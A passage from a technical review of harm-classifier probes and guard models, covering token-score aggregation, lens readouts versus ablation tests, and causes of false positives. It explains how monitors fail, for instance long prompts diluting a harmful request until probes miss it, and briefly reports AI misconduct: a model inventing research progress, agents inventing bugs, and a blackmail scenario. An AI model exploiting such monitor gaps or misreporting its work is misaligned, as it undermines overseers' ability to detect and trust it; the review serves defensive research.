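The maximum may not always fail this badly. The probe had learned only from last tokens, so its scores at other positions may be arbitrary. The maximum also covered all prompt positions, which may include the fixed markers that a chat system puts before the user's text. If every prompt opens with the same markers, one high score there would flag every prompt. Doda doesn't say where the benign prompts reached their highest scores.

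The third rule uses the sequence of states instead of one score per token. Doda applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most, and kept 64 numbers per token. Doda then fit two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model assumes that a sequence switches between a few unobserved conditions, here two. Each condition produces vectors with its own average and spread, and the model also estimates how likely each switch is.

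The score of a new prompt is the difference between the two log-probabilities, divided by its length:

s = (log p_harmful − log p_harmless) / T.

Suppose the eight-token request has a log-probability of −1,600 under the harmful model and −1,580 under the harmless one. Its score is −20/8 = −2.5, so the harmless model fits better. Doda chose the threshold using only the training prompts, not XSTest.

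The trajectory model also caught more of the harmful test prompts than the last-token probe did, so its lower false-positive rates didn't come from flagging fewer prompts overall. Evidence visible at earlier tokens can be absent at the last one, and a rule that uses the whole sequence can still detect it.

The order of the states may not have made the difference, because the trajectory model also learned from all token positions and used only the user's text. A model that ignored order might do just as well. Shuffling each prompt's token states before fitting and scoring would test this. Prompt length may also play a part, since longer benign XSTest prompts tended to get higher harm scores, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48.

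Doda presents the method as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector, and warns that the hidden conditions aren't mechanisms inside the language model. A switch between conditions at "process" would therefore not show that the language model had changed its interpretation there.

### Training token scores from one label per text

A system that monitors an answer while a model is writing it needs a score at every token position, but the training data usually has just one label for the whole text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains a linear probe to produce these scores for its Claude models. The probe takes the states of all layers at one token position as input.

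The first part of the method is smoothing. During training, the score at each position is the average of the latest 16 token scores:

z_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−15)) / 16.

A single token with an unusually high score then has limited influence. If a text has fewer than 16 tokens, the method averages all of them, so the running example would get a score of −1.75.

The second part deals with the labels. Suppose a harmful text starts innocently and has a smoothed score of −3 early on and 4 later. The usual training penalty, binary cross-entropy, is 3.05 for the early score and 0.02 for the later one. Averaging the two would push the probe to treat the innocent opening as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each penalty by a softmax over the smoothed scores:

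loss = Σ w_t × penalty_t, where w_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_j).

The early position gets a weight of about 0.1 per cent, which reduces the total penalty from 1.53 under a plain average to 0.02. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with little penalty. If a harmless text has the same two scores, the score of 4 incurs a penalty of 4.02 and keeps almost all of the weight. Training therefore strongly discourages confident false alarms, which matter because one flag blocks the rest of the answer.

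Despite the similar formula, this is not the softmax-weighted mean of McKenzie and colleagues. There the softmax weights the scores that make up the decision, and here it weights the training penalties. In use, the Anthropic probe keeps a moving average:

m_t = α s_t + (1 − α) m_(t−1).

A flag at any point counts, so the decision depends on the maximum smoothed score. In the running example, with m_0 = 0 and α = 0.5, the smoothed score peaks at 0.84 on the word after "kill", and the system flags the request. With α = 0.1, the smoothed score stays below zero.

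Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get around the safeguards. Smoothing and the weighted loss each reduced the share of successful attacks, and the combination worked best. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separately trained classifiers did.

In the complete system, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of real traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score combined both results. In a month-long trial alongside the live service, the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. This figure includes justified refusals, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

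A cluster of high-scoring tokens can still dominate a smoothed score, so *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) averages several of the highest-scoring windows.

### Long texts need a different rule

Averages have another weakness when the harmful part is a tiny fraction of the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested the probes on long prompts in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

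A probe that averaged its scores across token positions missed 14 per cent of the short attacks and 99 per cent of the long ones. A probe that used learned attention missed 10 and 88 per cent, respectively.

An attention probe can work on short texts and fail on long ones. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, each scoring 4, and all other tokens score −3. The probe gives each request token 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, a difference of 5 before the softmax. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request gets 94 per cent of the weight and the combined score is 3.6. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the request gets 1.6 per cent and the combined score is −2.9.

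In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks. This is the opposite of the "overtriggering" on long texts that they say softmax weighting leads to.

Their alternative, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with maxima:

score = Σ over heads k of max_t (v_k · y_t).

Here y_t is the token's state after a small network has transformed it, and each head has its own learned vector v_k. Ordinary tokens don't lower a maximum, but each one could cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores too high by chance, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 per cent for a text of 1,000 tokens and 59 per cent for one of 900,000.

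Results on the long prompts show this trade-off.

| Rule | Attacks missed (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Learned attention | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| Maximum over attention-weighted windows | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Learned attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 |

Kramár and colleagues selected the fifth rule for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Distant text therefore can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single token has less influence than under a plain maximum. Training attention on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. No rule was best on every test set, and many differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

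### Choosing among tokens and layers

All of these rules combine token positions. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, extended the idea to the whole grid of states. Their probes first combine the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers. In the simpler of their two learned versions, both steps are weighted sums:

v(ℓ) = Σ_t a(ℓ, t) h(ℓ, t)

v = Σ_ℓ b(ℓ) v(ℓ).

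A linear label head turns v into class scores. This makes it possible to split the class margin exactly into contributions from individual cells. Apart from a constant, the contribution of layer ℓ and token position t is

b(ℓ) × a(ℓ, t) × (w_flag − w_safe) · h(ℓ, t).

If layer 20 has a weight of 0.2, "kill" has a weight of 0.05 within that layer, and the last factor is 4, the cell adds 0.04 to the margin. A cell with a large weight contributes nothing if the last factor is zero, so a map of the weights alone can be misleading. The contributions themselves describe only the probe's final sum. The state at "process" may already contain information from "kill", and changing one state would also change the weights.

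Learned weights improved accuracy. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to chatbots, fixed pooling (a mean or a coordinate-wise maximum) scored an F1 of 73.5 out of 100, the weighted sums 80.5, and a larger attention network 84.5. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the probes on another dataset and tested them on ToxicChat, all three did worse but ranked in the same order. They attribute the gains mainly to where the probes read. Probe size may also matter, because the three versions have about 3,000, 100,000 and 35 million trainable values.

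On ToxicChat, the probe's layer weights were spread over layers 17 to 28 for prompts it correctly labelled toxic, and were mostly on the last two layers for prompts it correctly labelled harmless. When the probe made a mistake, the weights resembled those for the class it had wrongly predicted.

Part of this spread comes from the probe's design. Before the softmax, the probe limits each layer's raw weight to between −1 and 1. With 29 sets of states, including the initial encodings, a single layer can get at most about 21 per cent of the total weight. Even if one layer were enough, the probe would have to spread most of its weight over the others.

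*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) combined layers differently, using only the last token. At each layer of nine language models, it measured how far that token's state was on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary. A classifier based on summaries of these distances reached an average AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer. With the threshold set to flag 3 per cent of harmless prompts, the classifier caught 7.9 percentage points more of the harmful ones.

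Most of the performance on this task came from the level of the margins, measured by, for example, their most extreme value and how many layers were on the unsafe side. Changes in the margin from one layer to the next added little.

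## Does the classifier use the concepts that the lens shows?

Suppose a lens shows violence in a harm classifier at layer 6, and the class margin first favours "harmful" at layer 9. It's tempting to draw three conclusions:

- Violence is decodable at layer 6.
- Violence becomes decodable before the label does.
- Violence contributes to the label.

The readout is direct evidence that the concept of violence is decodable and, for that lens and threshold, that it comes before the label. It can't establish that the concept contributes to the label, because the classifier might compute both from the word "kill" without using the concept to compute the label. Testing this requires changing the concept inside the model and measuring the effect on the margin.

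None of the tests below used a dedicated harm classifier. The closest tests used language models that classify text when prompted. The others used chat models, a coding model and models that also accept images.

### Why order doesn't show use

The word "kill" could lead to a flag in two ways:

"kill" → violence → flag

violence ← "kill" → flag

In the upper diagram, the classifier infers violence from the word "kill", then infers the flag from violence. In the lower one, it has learned that texts containing "kill" are usually harmful, so it infers the flag directly from the word. It still represents violence, perhaps because the pretrained model already did, but the flag doesn't depend on it. If the direct route takes nine layers and the violence concept takes six, violence will appear before the flag in every text.

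Both diagrams therefore predict the same heatmap and the same correlation between violence and flags. Their predictions differ only if someone changes the violence concept but leaves the word "kill" in the text. The margin should then fall in the upper diagram and stay the same in the lower one.

Many classifiers probably combine the two. If the violence concept adds 2 to the margin and the direct route adds 1, removing the concept reduces the margin from 3 to 1. The label is still "harmful", so a test that recorded only labels would miss the effect.

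### Removing a concept

The test needs a direction v for the concept, scaled to length 1. In a guard model, this can be the J-lens direction for a word such as "violence". In a model with a label head, it can be the weights of a probe. The researcher chooses a layer and a token position, using texts that play no part in the test, and removes the state's component along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h · v = 3 and h′ = (0, 4). The researcher runs the classifier's remaining layers on h′ and subtracts the new margin from the original one. A positive difference means that the concept was raising the margin.

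Almost any change to a state will move the margin a little, so the result needs a comparison with random directions. Simply removing the state's component along a random direction would be too mild a control. In a state of 768 numbers, that component is typically only about 1/28 of the state's length, while a concept's component may be several times larger. The fair comparison subtracts a random vector of the same size as the part removed for the concept:

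h″ = h − (h · v)u,

where u is a random direction of length 1. If the concept lowers the margin more than 990 of 1,000 random directions do, the drop is unlikely to come from disturbance alone.

Like random concept sets, random directions may be too weak a baseline, because the model may respond more strongly to any meaningful direction than to a random one. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested emotion directions in the chat model Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where it could attempt blackmail. Adding these directions to the model's states seemed to have specific effects, but the evidence weakened when the researchers compared them with directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

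### Swapping one concept for another

Removing a concept may lower the margin simply because it damages the state. A swap is a stricter test because it predicts what should happen instead. Let c_s be the strength of the concept to take out and c_t the strength of its replacement. The swap exchanges the two and leaves the rest of the state unchanged:

h′ = h + (c_t − c_s)(v_s − v_t).

If violence has a strength of 5 and computing a strength of 1, swapping them gives violence a strength of 1 and computing a strength of 5. Lens directions often overlap, so the researcher has to calculate both strengths together to avoid counting the shared part twice.

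Swapping violence for computing in "How do I kill a person?" should lower the margin, while swapping violence for another harmful concept, such as poisoning, should leave it high. In the Python request, swapping computing for violence should raise the margin.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude models the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal states, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

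These results are convincing partly because random damage would rarely produce the right number of legs for an ant. A changed label in a two-label classifier is much weaker evidence, since any disturbance that changes the label must produce the other one. To be convincing there, the swap has to work in both directions and do better than swaps between unrelated concepts.

A concept direction might also work because it contains part of the label. Suppose a linear label head takes its input directly from the final state. Removing v from that state lowers the margin by exactly

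(h · v) × (w_flag − w_safe) · v.

This happens with any direction that overlaps the label direction, whether or not the classifier computed the label from the concept. Gurnee and colleagues checked for a similar problem by swapping the intermediate concept and the answer at different depths. If swapping "spider" worked only because its direction contained some of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. But the concept swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier. The equivalent test for a classifier is to swap the violence direction and the label direction, each separately, at every layer.

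Sometimes the order in a readout matches the order of the computation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21 first, then 42, then 49. Separate interventions on the model's states confirmed that each number mattered to the answer at about the depth where it appeared.

### What it means when nothing changes

If removing the concept of violence at the token "kill" in layer 6 leaves the margin unchanged, the classifier may not use the concept, or it may have another copy of it. Attention may already have copied the information to a later token position by layer 6, or layer 7 may compute it again from the word.

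Suppose a classifier holds two copies of the concept of violence, each with a value of 4, and its margin equals the larger of the two. Removing either copy leaves the margin at 4, while removing both reduces it to zero. Testing each copy separately would therefore show no effect, even though violence determines the entire margin. For this reason, it makes sense to repeat the test with the concept removed from all token positions and several layers at once, using controls that cover the same places.

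An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how later layers can restore a concept. For 90 two-step prompts, they estimated a direction for the unspoken concept without using the J-lens. They split this direction into a part built from 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder.

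They then swapped the remainder again while holding the concept's J-lens strengths at their original values. Only 6 per cent of answers now changed as predicted, so most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers writing the new concept into J-lens directions. If later layers can write a concept in, they can probably also restore one that a researcher has removed. Holding the concept's strength down in those layers prevents this.

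A test can also fail because the lens gives the wrong direction for a concept. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals or number words in simple prompts. The swaps gave the predicted answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept's direction was already weak. The model clearly can calculate with small numbers, so it either does this outside the J-lens directions or uses directions that don't match the number words. A null result is more informative if the same swap works on a task that definitely needs the concept.

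Removing a concept can even have opposite effects at different layers. In 63 tests, a sentence implied something such as France, and the model had to name a different country. Removing "France" between about 38 and 54 per cent of the model's depth made it roughly five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake, while removing it between 75 and 92 per cent made this mistake less likely. The model apparently needed the concept in the earlier layers to avoid the word. A classifier that has learned exceptions such as "kill a process" might also need the violence concept to leave such phrases unflagged.

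### How five attention heads repeated false labels

In an older study, *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) combined a lens with ablation on text classification. They gave language models a series of labeled texts, followed by a new text to label. They used 14 datasets on topics including sentiment, news and hate speech. In one condition, the example labels were all wrong in a consistent way. For example, every negative review might be labeled "positive".

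One study applied the logit lens at each layer and checked which label scored highest. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was similar after correct and false examples up to layer 13, then diverged between layers 13 and 14 in all but two datasets. After false examples, the label decoded at layer 16 was more accurate than the final answer in all but one dataset.

The readout suggested that late layers were copying the false labels, but it couldn't show which components did this. Halawi and colleagues suspected the attention heads, the separate units in each attention step, because only attention can bring in information from earlier examples. They switched off different parts of GPT-J after layer 16 and measured average accuracy.

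| Parts switched off | Accuracy after false examples (%) | Accuracy after correct examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| MLPs | 38.0 | 65.8 |
| Attention heads | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| Both | 47.7 | 64.0 |

In GPT-J, the late attention heads accounted for almost all of the accuracy lost after false examples. But in the larger GPT-NeoX, switching off the late heads didn't improve accuracy after false examples.

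Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. They chose five heads in GPT-J, about 1 per cent of the total, using a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals. Setting the output of these heads to zero reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones by an average of 38.9 per cent across the 14 real datasets. Doing the same to five random heads barely reduced it. The chosen heads also raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with an average difference of −0.04 for random groups of heads.

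When only half of the example labels were false, removing the five heads narrowed the gap by 15 per cent on average. But on the hate speech dataset Ethos, removing them widened the gap by 5 per cent, while removing random heads narrowed it by 7 per cent.

A dedicated classifier doesn't receive labelled examples with each text, so these particular heads may have no equivalent in it. The procedure is still useful because the lens narrowed the search to certain layers and the ablation tested a specific explanation. Halawi and colleagues warn that setting a component to zero can put the model in an unusual state, and suggest using its average output instead. For a concept direction, the corresponding formula is

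h′ = h − (h · v − a)v,

where a is the average of h · v over ordinary texts.

### Simple classification survives without the displayed concepts

The most direct evidence on whether labels depend on the concepts in a readout comes from a broader ablation by Gurnee and colleagues. At every token position in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found the ten most active J-lens directions and removed the state's component along each. They did this across a band of layers, using a wider band for a stronger ablation. They didn't remove the directions for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning and not just stop it from writing an answer.

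The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Translation, summaries and analogies also became much worse, falling well below the normal level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. But sentiment classification was essentially unaffected, as were judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting an answer from a passage.

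A model can therefore compute a simple label without most of the concepts that the J-lens shows prominently. This is a strong reason not to treat a list of those concepts as an explanation of the label. But this doesn't prove that the intact model ignores them, because it may have several ways to compute the label and need only one.

The ablation was also incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, but they removed only ten. Label words such as "positive" were probably exempt from the ablation at the position where the model gives its answer. The result is therefore better evidence about concepts that lead to a label than about how the model represents the label itself.

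The tests didn't include harm detection. An open threat may be as easy to classify as a positive review, while a request that is dangerous only because of an unusual dose may need something closer to two-step reasoning. If so, removing the concepts that the lens shows would affect a guard model's decisions on implied harm more than its decisions on explicit harm.

Another experiment shows that a model may use a displayed concept for one task but not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in a language that the text didn't name. They then swapped the concept of that language for the concept of another at the question's token positions. The table shows an example in which they swapped Spanish for French.

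| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage change language? | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks. Swapping it changed the answer in nearly every trial when the model had to name the language or work something out from it. The swap had little effect when the model had to continue the text or detect a change of language, which is a yes-or-no classification.

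The swap didn't alter the states in the passage, so the model could still get information about the language from there. It may therefore have represented Spanish when it detected the change. Still, the result shows that finding "Spanish" in a readout at the question isn't enough to tell which answers depend on that concept.

The concepts that the lens shows can also strongly affect a model's behavior. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on reports about software bugs that an AI agent had invented. Scores for dishonesty ranged from 0, for admitting the invention, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the J-lens.

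Removing the directions of 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22, close to the original level. The same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second test of deception, the removal reversed only part of the improvement. A classifier study could copy this design by removing the violence set from both the pretrained model and the fine-tuned classifier, with the same label head trained on each.

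### Information that doesn't determine the answer

Even when a concept can be decoded from a model's hidden states, the model may give an answer that contradicts it. *Encoded but Unused* estimates how often this happens when vision-language models describe the colour, material or shape of an object. For example, if a model calls a red traffic light green, the paper uses the logit lens to compare the ranks of "red" and other colours in the hidden states for that part of the picture. A small classifier combines the comparisons from all layers. Another probe checks whether the model has located the object.

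By this measure, the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4 per cent of errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0 per cent of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But probes make mistakes, so the paper also calculates a lower bound. It adds visual noise to the object and counts how often the probes then find no evidence:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors without detected evidence) / (the same share after adding noise).

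If the shares are 15 and 60 per cent, at least 75 per cent of errors occurred even though the evidence was present. This assumes that the probes would find nothing at least as often if the evidence were missing as they do after the noise. The actual lower bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen.

The word "unused" is slightly too strong, because the paper's definition also includes evidence that the model used without success. For example, the evidence for red may have raised the score of "red" from 1 to 3 while "green" still won with 4. Similarly, a computing concept might lower the margin for the Python request from 3 to 1. The classifier would still flag the request, but the concept would have contributed to the decision.

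Making the text positions attend more to the object corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where evidence was detected and 12 per cent of the others, which gives some support to the diagnosis. Most of the errors remained, so access to the evidence was only part of the problem.

Some readouts predict the subject of a text better than they predict what the model will do with it. Fomin and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's internal states at the end of unsafe texts, just before the model continued them. The probes identified the subject area almost perfectly (AUC 0.999). The best probe for the model's later behaviour reached an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Behaviour probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six combinations.

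The researchers also found a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen coding model from its original version, but the score along that direction never crossed the warning threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text. A violence probe could similarly fail to predict the classifier's label if it detects the subject of crime while the label depends on whether the text gives instructions.

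### Lenses as a source of hypotheses

A readout can help researchers choose which concepts to test, even if it doesn't prove that the classifier uses them. For a model with 30 layers, a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, removing each vocabulary token's direction separately at each layer and text position would take 300 million tests. A lens can rank all the candidates after one pass through the model, and the researcher can then test the ten most plausible ones.

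Lens readouts can also suggest explanations that aren't obvious from the output. Gurnee and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about AI research and received fabricated results. Its answer didn't mention them and reported invented progress instead. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was processing the fabricated results, which suggests that it had taken them for an attempt to manipulate it rather than overlooked them. A researcher could test this by removing those concepts and checking whether the answer then mentions the results.

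Halawi and colleagues also argue that a successful logit-lens readout is more meaningful than a successful probe, because the lens finds only information in the directions that the model's output step uses. But later layers can override an early label, as they did after the false examples.

The shortlist will miss some concepts that the model uses. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to predict the next word of a story in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but "past" did not appear in the J-lens. The concept appeared only when they asked Claude when the events took place.

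Testing a whole shortlist produces chance hits, just as searching a whole grid does. If ten concepts have no effect on the label and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the ablation test by accident, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. Any concept that passes therefore needs a second test on new texts.

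## Do the readouts explain false positives?

Suppose a harm classifier flags "How do I kill a Python process?", and a lens shows "murder" and "attack" near the top of the vocabulary at "kill". At least five explanations are compatible with this readout, and each calls for a different fix, so the readout alone doesn't show that the classifier represented the request as violent.

| Explanation | Expected readout | What should remove the flag |
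|---|---|---|
| Later context fails to correct a harmful sense of "kill" | Violence is still decodable at "process" and at the position that determines the label, and computing is weak there | Swapping violence for computing in the model's states |
| One token dominates the aggregation rule | Computing is clear at "process", but the score at "kill" decides | A rule that gives "kill" less influence |
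| The classifier learned a shortcut from its training data | No particular concept has to appear, and removing violence may change little | Training data in which the word or format no longer predicts the label |
| The threshold is badly placed | The readout resembles those of harmless texts that pass, and the margin is only just above the threshold | A slightly higher threshold |
| The label "harmless" is debatable | The readout resembles those of harmful texts | A corrected label, with no change to the classifier |

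The explanations can also combine. For example, a classifier may learn from its training data to give "kill" a very high score, and the aggregation rule may then let that score determine the classification.

Of the four studies below, two trained probes on the internal states of language models, and two inferred causes from the outputs of guard models. None used a lens, so although they provide evidence for some of the explanations, they don't test the readout patterns in the table.

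### Probes that react to a few words

He et al. studied streaming probes, which score a conversation token by token as a model generates its answer. They attribute many false positives on harmless biology texts to a few salient terms. In one example, someone writing a science-fiction novel asks for names of fictional diseases, and an existing probe flags the request because of words such as "Neo-Ebola".

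Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on a substantial amount of harmless biology text, but false positives persisted. From this, He and colleagues conclude that the training objective is also at fault, not just a lack of such text in the training data. Their evidence comes from earlier probes, not from an experiment that varied the amount of harmless text, so it doesn't rule out that more or better examples would help.

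Their own objective keeps the earlier smoothing, in which z_t is the average of the latest 16 token scores. It then averages the eight highest values:

text score = (sum of the 8 highest z_t) / 8.

Training compares this score with the label of the whole text. For harmless texts only, it also penalizes large variation in the smoothed scores, with more weight on the high ones. The aim is to make the probe rely on consistent evidence instead of isolated spikes.

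The table gives results on biology texts for probes on three chat models. The measure is an area under the curve, in per cent, with emphasis on false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent.

| Training objective | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier objective (Cunningham and colleagues) | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Eight highest averages | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
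| Eight highest averages and penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

He and colleagues report that a new objective raises the share of harmful texts caught by 35.55 per cent when the false-positive rate is fixed at 1 per cent, so the objective clearly matters. It's less clear that the new objective works by requiring several separate pieces of evidence, because the 16-token windows overlap and the same piece can fall in more than one.

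Suppose every token in a harmless text scores −1, except for one that scores 31. Each 16-token window containing that token averages (31 − 15)/16 = 1. If enough text follows, 16 windows contain it, so the eight highest averages are all 1 and the text gets a positive score. A single token can therefore meet a requirement that was supposed to need more than one. Both probes also apply the same kind of moving average in use, so the improvement probably comes from the token scores that training with the new objective produces.

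In a second test aimed more directly at keywords, He and colleagues combined 64 terms related to biological weapons with 12 harmless contexts, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and questions about word origins. One language model wrote the prompts, and another rated how suspicious they were from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only the 448 prompts rated 1.

Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. The new objective beat the earlier one by only 1.53 points of AUC on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen, and it came second among the methods tested on both models. A language model fine-tuned to answer "YES" or "NO" had a similar drop, even though it has no rule for combining token scores, so the aggregation rule can't be the whole explanation. Both kinds of system may have learned that the terms in these prompts usually occur in harmful texts.

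For the biology texts, the study's probes took the outputs of the attention steps as input, because these worked better than the residual stream on all three models. A standard lens applied to the residual stream would therefore show words for different vectors from the ones the probes score.

### Does each extra trigger word raise the risk?

NotInject is a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for a model in a text. Any flag on these prompts is a false positive. Lek and colleagues ran several guard models on them and sorted the false positives by how many of these trigger words each prompt contained. The percentages and counts they report imply 113 prompts in each group.

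| Guard model | 1 trigger (%) | 2 triggers (%) | 3 triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77 | 5.31 | 10.62 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 0.88 | 3.54 |
| WildGuard | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.65 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction guard that Lek and colleagues propose also had no false positives. Only Granite Guardian had a large increase in false positives, from 2 prompts to 12. If the number of triggers made no difference, at least 12 of these 14 false positives would fall in the three-trigger group less than 1 per cent of the time. Qwen3Guard's increase from 0 to 4 is much weaker evidence, since all four would fall in that group by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

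If each trigger independently had a 1.77 per cent chance of causing a flag, Granite would flag 5.2 per cent of prompts with three triggers (1 − 0.9823³). The actual rate was twice as high, which suggests that the effects of several triggers add up. That would be evidence against the explanation that a single dominant token causes the flag, but the estimate for one trigger is based on only two flagged prompts. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as length.

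Granite's false positives had an average confidence of 61 per cent with one trigger and 71 per cent with three, so a somewhat higher threshold would probably remove many of them. WildGuard's only false positive in the two-trigger group had a confidence of 99 per cent, so no reasonable threshold would remove it.

### When context doesn't correct the meaning

A guard model can also fail to use the part of a text that makes an alarming phrase harmless. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an XSTest request for credit card details. They wrote two variants, one that moves the phrase "credit card details" and one that tests whether guards account for the card's owner being fictional. Just moving the phrase reversed some guards' decisions.

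A shortcut based only on which words occur would give the same result wherever the phrase appeared. The reversal therefore suggests that the order of the text affects how the guards combine the phrase with its context. But this evidence comes from one request with two variants, and the outputs don't show how the guards interpreted the phrase.

He et al. found a similar failure when most of their probes flagged requests for advice on winning a computer game in which players spread a virus. They also report that performance declines in long professional conversations full of technical terms. Such false positives don't fit the idea of one dominant token very well, because the alarming subject runs through the whole text.

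A lens could show whether the model lost the context during processing, which outputs can't show. If "game" and "player" rank high while the model processes the request, but only disease words remain decodable at the position that determines the label, the context was available and later lost. If the game never becomes decodable, the model may not have represented it, or the lens may have missed it.

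### Shortcuts that disappear with their dataset

Developers often build a training set from several datasets, some entirely harmful and some entirely harmless. A classifier can then do well by recognising which dataset a text came from. Fomin (2026) checked for this in *When Benchmarks Lie* by training probes on all but one dataset and testing them on the one left out.

The benchmark had 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary texts. The main probe was a logistic regression on the final-layer state of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. With the usual random splits, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, its AUC was 0.996. When the probe was tested on datasets it had not been trained on, the AUC fell to 0.912. The drops for the three other language models in the main comparison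 were 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

The clearest example of false positives comes from the Enron collection of ordinary business emails. A probe trained partly on Enron emails flagged 0.8 per cent of the collection's test emails, while one trained without any Enron emails flagged 17.4 per cent. The figures come from different samples of the collection, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

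One likely reason is that several other datasets hide attacks inside emails. Without the Enron collection, the email format would appear in the training data mostly with attacks. The probe takes input from only one token position, so an aggregation rule over tokens can't be the cause.

Fomin also looked for shortcuts among the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature j, he compared its weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset i:

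retention = minimum over i of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets).

A feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.03. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights in each model, 14 were shortcuts in Llama and 22 in Gemma-3-27B. The share in Llama depends strongly on the cut-off, rising from 14 per cent at 0.3 to 56 per cent at 0.7.

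Some shortcuts only identified a dataset, while others looked like good signs of an attack. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, yet they lost most of their weight when a particular dataset was missing. The name of such a feature could sound relevant to harm, and a reader could not tell from it that the feature depended on that dataset.

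But removing all 14 features changed the overall AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap, and suggests that other features compensate. Scores for individual texts may also change even when the overall AUC barely does. To find out whether a feature caused a particular false positive, one would have to remove the feature and measure the margin for that text.

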